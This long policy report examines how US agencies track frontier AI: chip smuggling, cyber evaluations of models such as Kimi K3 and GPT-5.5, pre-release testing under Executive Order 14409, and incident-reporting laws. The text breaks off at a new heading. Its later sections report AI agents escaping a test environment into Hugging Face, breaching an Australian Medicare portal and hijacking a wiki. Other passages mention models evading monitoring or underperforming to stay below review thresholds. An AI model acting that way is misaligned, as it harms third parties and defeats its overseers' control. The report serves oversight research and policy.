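Trade statistics can reveal some of what the licence files lack. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records often differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as classifying the same goods differently, so the mismatch suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. Across all routes, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of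 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country, or eight times the capacity at Horinger.

Because the range is so wide, chip counts are probably better at showing a change in direction than an exact total. For example, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that tighter controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors.

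### Tests of models that anyone can obtain

CAISI has examined several Chinese models that anyone can download or use online. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of subjects and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The Epoch index shows a similar gap. V4 Pro scored 149 that month, just below the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August.

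CAISI's most recent published evaluation of a Chinese model is of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model together and published the results a week later, before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. It compares Kimi K3 with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June.

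The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code inside the Chrome browser. The model gets a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for milestones, starting with reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

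In the second test, called The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models tested earlier finished in six and seven out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of this testing.

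UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests, so the model's place on CAISI's overall cyber scale depends on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the other models' places. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route built for attackers. A real company would be harder to break into, unless its security was very poor.

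The comparison may also understate how dangerous Kimi K3 is relative to its rivals. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal who buys access to one of those models gets the version with safeguards on. They could use Kimi K3 more or less as the testers did, and after the release of the weights could train it further for hacking. The gap in what an ordinary attacker can do with the models is therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores.

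Critics have also complained about how the government handles its test results. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Lutnick oversees CAISI and wants that answer, which gives the centre some reason to avoid finding a different one, though its V4 Pro result at least fits Epoch's figures. A former State Department official complains in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models has been slow and sporadic. The official writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government.

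Private groups can do this kind of testing too. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch gave GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed with Chrome. An agency assessment based on GLM-5.2's modest scores would have been out of date within months.

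### Intelligence on foreign laboratories

Secret intelligence can fill some of these gaps, at least for foreign developers. An intercepted message or an informant might reveal that a laboratory in Beijing has finished a model it has not announced, that a training run failed, or that the government is taking over a project. Satellites and benchmarks are poor at detecting any of these. An informant could also explain a new training method, which a satellite photograph would not show.

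An engineer who tells a friend that the next model will beat everything from OpenAI may be boasting, and so may a laboratory director who wants money from the state. Physical evidence helps agencies check secret reports. If an informant describes an enormous training run but agencies can't find enough chips for it, either the informant is wrong or the agencies have missed some chips.

Recruitment may also expose a large secret project. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours international limits on AI development. Agencies could watch for well-known researchers who stop publishing or leave their jobs without explanation.

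Agencies publish little of what they learn on their own about frontier AI. In the annual threat assessment of March 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It added that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models for deception and to support cyberattacks. Statements like these describe China's aims, but not how good a particular laboratory's next model will be. If the agencies have such estimates, they keep them classified.

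### Legal limits on collection inside the United States

The agencies can't simply use the same methods on American developers, which count as "United States persons" under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, just as citizens do. To intercept a US person's communications for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to convince a special court that there is probable cause to believe the target is an agent of a foreign power, and a company does not become such an agent by building a dangerous model.

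Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and must periodically renew, lets the government target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each. The government can compel American communications companies to hand over those foreigners' messages. An AI company that stores its users' conversations might well count as a communications company under the section, and the NSA could then learn what a foreign hacker had asked a chatbot. But the section forbids targeting a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages, and a hacker's chats would reveal little about the company's next model.

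Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the collection that the act does not, mainly abroad. Agencies may collect only certain categories of information about US persons, such as information that is public or that the person has agreed to share, and must follow procedures that the attorney general has approved. The order also bars intelligence agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. Training a model in Texas seems clearly to be a domestic activity for an American company.

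The NSA picks up some information about American developers by accident. If it intercepts a Chinese official discussing code stolen from OpenAI, it has lawfully learned something about OpenAI. Its reports normally replace the company's name with a general description unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence.

To learn anything more systematically, agencies need companies' consent or a law that requires companies to report. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that governments used to learn of new frontier models only when a company announced one or chose to tell them beforehand. Biden's 2023 executive order required some reporting, but Trump rescinded it. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before large training runs and report their biggest data centers. Agencies can already find most of these data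 centers by satellite, so notice of training runs would be more valuable to them.

### Unreleased models and better methods

Benchmark scores and CAISI's tests of Chinese models cover only systems that outsiders can use. A new data center or a surge in hiring might make outsiders suspect that a developer has a stronger unreleased model, but they would not know what it could do.

Algorithmic advances, which are improvements in how developers design and train models, are harder still to see. They let a company reach the same ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose reaching some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today. A year from now it would take about 33,000 at the slow end and fewer than 1,700 at the fast end, few enough to fit in a building that wouldn't draw a satellite analyst's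 attention. Agencies therefore can't easily judge what a country's chip count means without knowing how good its engineers' methods are, and experts' estimates of the general rate of progress differ twentyfold.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a small cluster, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a foreign service stole the weights of an American model, it could start using them without building anything new.

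## How do agencies test models before release?

US agencies need access from the developer to test an unreleased model, and they can get it by two routes, both formally voluntary. Developers have signed testing agreements with CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, since 2024. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 added the second route in 2026, in which the NSA and other agencies use classified tests to measure a model's hacking ability.

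### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026, and the one with Google covers its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

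NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines agreements that let CAISI evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterward, and do research with the developer. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix problems before customers encounter them. Later testing is useful because people keep finding ways around a model's restrictions, and new software tools can make the same model more capable.

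Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block them. If the ordinary version refuses a tester's request to attack a server, the tester learns that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. A security agency needs to know that too, because attackers sometimes find wording that gets past a refusal, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters.

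A model without safeguards is also riskier to test. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of the test set-ups, the controls around them and the models' growing abilities. Government testers face the same danger, so they need a test network that a skilled attacker could not escape.

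The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which evaluators need for subjects such as nuclear weapons. The evaluators might have to run the model on government computers approved for classified information, in which case the developer would have to trust the government with a copy.

Few people at CAISI could judge a model's answers on such subjects, so the centre borrows experts. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from these departments:

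- Defense, including the NSA
- Energy, including ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

Members of the TRAINS taskforce work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-team exercises, which cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The institute created it under Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. Agencies can still lend each other experts without the memorandum, but they may now feel less obliged to.

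CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say how many of the evaluations were of unreleased models, and it says the agreements cover work both before and after release.

### A published test of GPT-5.5

The public sees little of this work. According to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the new executive order into effect. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the reported halt and credited the centre with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI did publish its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that summer, so the pause evidently had exceptions.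 These reports use American models as a standard of comparison. For example, CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published an evaluation of GPT-5.5. The institute uses two kinds of cyber test. The first is a set of narrow tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill at one of four difficulty levels. The second uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

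One of the ranges was The Last Ones, a 32-step break-in at a simulated company, which the institute later used to test Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, Digital Today reports. It was the second model to do so, after Claude Mythos Preview. No model had yet completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves.

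Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If GPT-5.5 succeeded in two, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56% (95% confidence interval), so the test can't show that it was better on this range than Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts. But an attacker may not need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working and a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting in at least once.

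The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defences. On a real network, a failed attempt might well alert someone. The institute also cautioned that its results came from a controlled environment and did not directly describe the version of GPT-5.5 sold to the public. The results do show that the model could plan a long attack and carry it out without help.

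The institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently, so it expected other developers' models to make similar gains soon. It seems to have been right, since by July the strongest models in the Kimi K3 comparison were completing The Last Ones in more than half of their attempts.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

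The second route begins with the developer, which can ask the government under section 3 whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. The text that the White House published does not require a developer to ask, and it does not specify how far along the model should be.

The model's cyber capabilities are then measured against classified benchmarks, which Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop and maintain. The order lets the agencies choose the tasks and set the threshold. They are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's results without seeing the tasks.

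The director of the NSA makes the decision, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Neither the Commerce Department nor Treasury is on this list, although Treasury helps lead the testing. The order first directs the agencies to determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. Mingyan Liu reads it as both in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

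If a model qualifies, the order lets its developer give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model early, and the word "other" suggests that the order's drafters counted the government as one of them. The 30 days are counted back from the other partners' access, not from public release, as people often say. If a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 March, government access could begin on 30 January. The public might get the model in April, or never, because the order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and public release.

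Agencies might therefore have much longer than 30 days before the public gets a model, if the developer lets them keep their access, or much less, since 30 days is a maximum. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

The order does not explain what should happen if a test goes badly. Agencies could urge the developer to fix the model or delay it, but section 3 gives them no power to forbid its release. (Some critics nevertheless consider the system "voluntary" in name only, as Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* puts it.)

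Finally, the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A company that makes software for hospitals, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own products before criminals had a model as capable. More partners could fix more flaws, but each one also adds to the risk that the model leaks. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners.

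### The framework of August 2026

Section 3 required the agencies to turn these steps into a voluntary framework within 60 days, and they did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the final version with industry but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even the companies that attended had been relying mostly on memory.

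Public knowledge of the framework's contents therefore comes largely from unnamed people who had heard about the document or seen it briefly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August has the fullest account. According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the weights to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

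Companies might apply that definition differently. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that developers and the White House may disagree about what counts as state of the art, although people familiar with the framework expected it to cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of Axios' sources said that the government in effect expects companies to know when they are building a new frontier model. This may work for those three companies, which talk to officials constantly, but it would be little help to a company that doesn't.

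The framework also sets rules for protecting models while the government has them. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and keep detailed logs of who did. Several officials would take part in each review, so no single office would be in charge of it.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Tests of a nearly finished model are more likely to reflect what customers will get, because an early version may change so much that its results soon become outdated. But a model can also do harm while it is still inside the company. OpenAI had announced the week before that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A government review just before release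 would have come too late to prevent that.

#### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. The exclusion may not last, since Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. In late August, DiMolfetta still described open models as outside the programme. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions.

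Excluding open-weight models probably makes little difference for now. Many of the best ones are Chinese, and the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary American scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for those. The exclusion may still seem odd, because open-weight models are the only kind that nobody can withdraw if a test finds something alarming.

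Tests of closed models also give some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model most capable of hacking when it was tested, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap keeps shrinking, officials will have less time to prepare. An American company might also publish an open model that matches the best closed ones, and the framework as reported would not cover it.

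#### Trusted partners

The best evidence that any of this is in use comes from a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed to obtain the framework. On 30 October, the group received a letter with an index of 30 documents that the government was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one is the seven-page framework itself and another 28 are emails and a letter telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

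These messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before they had finished the framework for approving them. The first message is dated the day Axios published *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The index also implies that someone had treated at least one model as covered, but it doesn't show whether the NSA had run the classified benchmarks on it.

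#### The dispute over publication

The White House has never planned to publish the framework. In August, officials defended this by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving, according to Mitchell. An official also told Axios, in effect, that something doesn't have to be shared with everyone just because it is unclassified.

By October the government was making a stronger claim, withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the August remark and with showing the document to company employees at a staff-level meeting. Officials may have classified it later, or only parts of it may be sensitive, but the government maintains that it cannot reasonably separate out any part for release. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

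The plaintiffs argue that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get them, without any law authorising it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing, but argues that this administration should not be trusted to test models in private because it has a history of favouring some companies and punishing others. The group can't tell from outside whether officials have misused the framework, but anyone who suspected favouritism would need to see the rules to check whether officials had followed them.

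Secrecy also hurts developers who were not at the meeting. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry worries that these companies won't volunteer for a review they know little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy gives large developers a competitive advantage because they have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company whose model unexpectedly became good at hacking is the sort of developer the government would most want to hear from, but it may not know whom to call.

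### Should the benchmarks be secret?

Few of the critics want the test questions published. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but no good reason to hide how the programme works.

There are fairly strong reasons to classify the test questions. If they were published, developers could train their models on them. A company that wanted to avoid a review could also weaken its model on just those tasks until it scored below the threshold for one. The best questions might involve real flaws in software that the government or its opponents use, and publishing those would directly help attackers.

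Agencies can keep a test secret and still publish its results. The British institute published how many steps its simulated attack had, how many attempts GPT-5.5 made and how many succeeded, and it could still use the same range to test Kimi K3 afterwards. The NSA could probably publish similar figures for some of its tests, although criminals might use a high score to choose which model to steal or misuse.

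Secrecy is more of a problem if the benchmark is bad. Epoch AI could find flaws in public benchmarks because it could inspect them. A classified benchmark may also have wrong answers or broken software, but far fewer people can notice them. Small samples can mislead too. If the NSA's threshold were success in a third of attempts at a simulated attack, GPT-5.5's two successes in ten would put it below the threshold, but another ten attempts might easily put it above. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA makes enough attempts to get a reliable result.

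In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. Universities or nonprofits run these centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when independent assessors check the security of cloud services for the government.

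Review by the centres would deal with technical errors better than with pressure from officials. The centres are independent of OpenAI but not of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and pays for much of their work. An assessor might readily point out a faulty question but hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold is wrong. Liu acknowledges that the review would also take time, though it would take less if the assessors checked the benchmarks in advance instead of reviewing every model during its 30 days.

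Liu also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners that describe the functions a partner performs, such as running critical infrastructure. This seems easier to accept. The government says it is withholding the partners' names because they come from developers' confidential customer lists, but general criteria would reveal no customers. They would also help a rejected company understand why it was turned down. Rejection matters commercially because a bank with early access can fix its software before a rival has seen the model.

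### Why only hacking?

The order requires the agencies to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and mentions no other kind. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber ability. The "national security risks" in the reported definition might be broader, but nobody outside the process can tell.

Apart from the alarm over Claude Mythos, agencies have practical reasons to start with hacking. It is comparatively easy to score, because an attack program either takes control of the target or it doesn't. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, evaluators may need biologists to judge its advice, or volunteers to try following it in a laboratory. The trusted-partner stage also suits hacking better, because a software company can fix a flaw within days of a model finding it, while hospitals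 can't make their patients immune to a new virus that quickly.

However, a threshold based on hacking is a poor way to find models that are dangerous for other reasons. It might work tolerably for general-purpose models. If hacking ability is a by-product of general improvement, as the British institute believes, a model that is unusually good at biology will often be good at hacking too, so the NSA will ask to see it. Once agencies have the model, the order's text does not limit them to cyber tests, but the unpublished terms on how they may use it might.

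A model built specifically for biology, however, might never reach the threshold. CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce cover biological risks, and a developer with an agreement could submit such a model for testing. But universities and small companies often build these models, and the five developers whose agreements CAISI has announced are all large AI companies.

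## What do developers tell the government, and what must they tell it?

No federal law now requires developers to tell the US government what their models can do, or to report when a model misbehaves. The testing agreements and early access are voluntary, and so are the warnings that companies issue about hackers who use their products. California and the European Union require some reports, and New York will from January 2027. But those reports go mainly to civilian offices, which don't have to pass them to a security agency.

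### The federal rule of 2023

For a little over a year, companies had a federal duty to report to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Biden created the duty in Executive Order 14110 under an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the government to demand information from companies, usually to find out whether the country can make enough of something.

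The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need roughly three months to do that much arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Belfield sorts what companies had to tell the government into four kinds of information:

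- notice of a frontier training run before it started
- the physical and digital security that protected the training and the weights
- large data centers, and large computing jobs for foreign customers
- the results of safety tests

The order's drafters based the threshold on computing power because a company can calculate it before training, but often discovers a model's abilities only afterward. Computing power is a rough guide to ability, though, and becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, without having to report it.

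The legal basis was also uncertain. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that the government had previously used section 705 only for limited surveys of the defence industry, so a court might have objected to a complicated reporting duty with no end date. They also doubted that BIS could share what it received with every agency that might need it, so the people who defend power grids might never have seen a report sent to Commerce.

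In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports. BIS had not finalized it when Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

### California, New York and the European Union

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does it reach a security agency? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | Only if state officials forward it, or if the suitable authority is one |
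| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect on 1 January 2027) | A similar kind of incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Not automatically |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (duties in force since August 2025) | A "serious incident"; separately, a model that reaches 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days for an incident, depending on the harm; two weeks for the model | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not automatically |

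SB 53 uses the old federal threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count. It requires developers of such models to report incidents, and the larger ones to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they handle catastrophic risks (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives a lawyer's summary). The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
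- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers must report most of these incidents only if someone is hurt. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high, at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists it among the law's limitations. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report it, even though this is one of the events American security agencies would most want to know about.

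Developers and members of the public submit reports through an online portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. Under the law, which CounselStack reproduces, the emergency office or the state's attorney general "may" send a report to the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and legislators may receive only redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). From 1 January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary without company names. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports California has received.

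New York's law is similar to California's but has a much shorter deadline. According to KPMG (2026), Illinois enacted a law in mid-2026 that is based on both and also includes incident reporting.

The European rules go further in some ways. A developer that offers a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. GPT-4 would have passed that threshold. The AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

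An American company might therefore have to tell the EU within five days that someone had stolen its model, while no general law required it to tell the US government. Narrower federal duties would apply in some cases. Companies with defence contracts, for example, generally have 72 hours to report a break-in that affects controlled defence information. In practice, most developers would surely call the FBI after a serious theft because they would want help.

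### Could federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can preempt (override) state AI laws with a federal law, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but doesn't cancel any of them by itself.

Two drafts in Congress would go further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their draft would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). That act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. In September, Senate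 negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

After the midterm elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). California's emergency office can already designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as SB 53's, and developers that follow that rule then comply with the state's. A new federal rule could therefore require developers to report directly to a federal agency without a fight over preemption.

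### Models that only the developer can use

Reporting matters most for unreleased models, because outsiders can't test them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model the public couldn't use. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

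Anyone who read the papers could see that the model was extraordinarily good at mathematics. They could reasonably suspect that it was also good at finding software flaws, but could not confirm this from the papers. OpenAI also chose when to publish them. It may have briefed agencies earlier under the voluntary arrangements, but if it had kept both the papers and the model to itself, officials would have had little chance of discovering how much progress it had made.

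SB 53 partly addresses this problem. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This makes SB 53 a rare American law that requires a company to tell a government something about a model it hasn't released. However, the summaries cover assessments the company has carried out, and the company largely decides what to assess. The required summaries are also about risk, so they may include little about how capable the model is.

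A company's safety framework should at least commit it to doing the assessments, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies promised only to take important steps "as appropriate" or said that they "may consider" them, which makes it hard to prove that a company has broken its promise. Most frameworks also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, so a new kind of danger might never appear in a summary.

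### The Medicare breach

A developer can report an incident only after noticing it. In June 2026 an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

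OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency in charge of the scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

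OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

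Top government officials therefore learned of the breach about three months after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record it and another 29 to send the email, and nine more days passed within the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Hollingworth also reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

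A law like SB 53 would probably not have helped much. Nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so the breach would not obviously count as a critical safety incident. If it did count, the 15-day reporting period would have started when OpenAI discovered the breach, which might have cut the 29-day wait by about two weeks. The law would not have shortened the longest delay. Better monitoring of agents during training and testing might have, and so might a known contact in Canberra who would read an urgent message the same day.

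OpenAI was slow to spot other incidents too. When its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In this case, the victim was a better source for the government than the developer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said one of the models involved was an internal prototype.

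A company can also know about an incident and not disclose it. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks (Nolan (2026)).

### The joint guidance of October 2026

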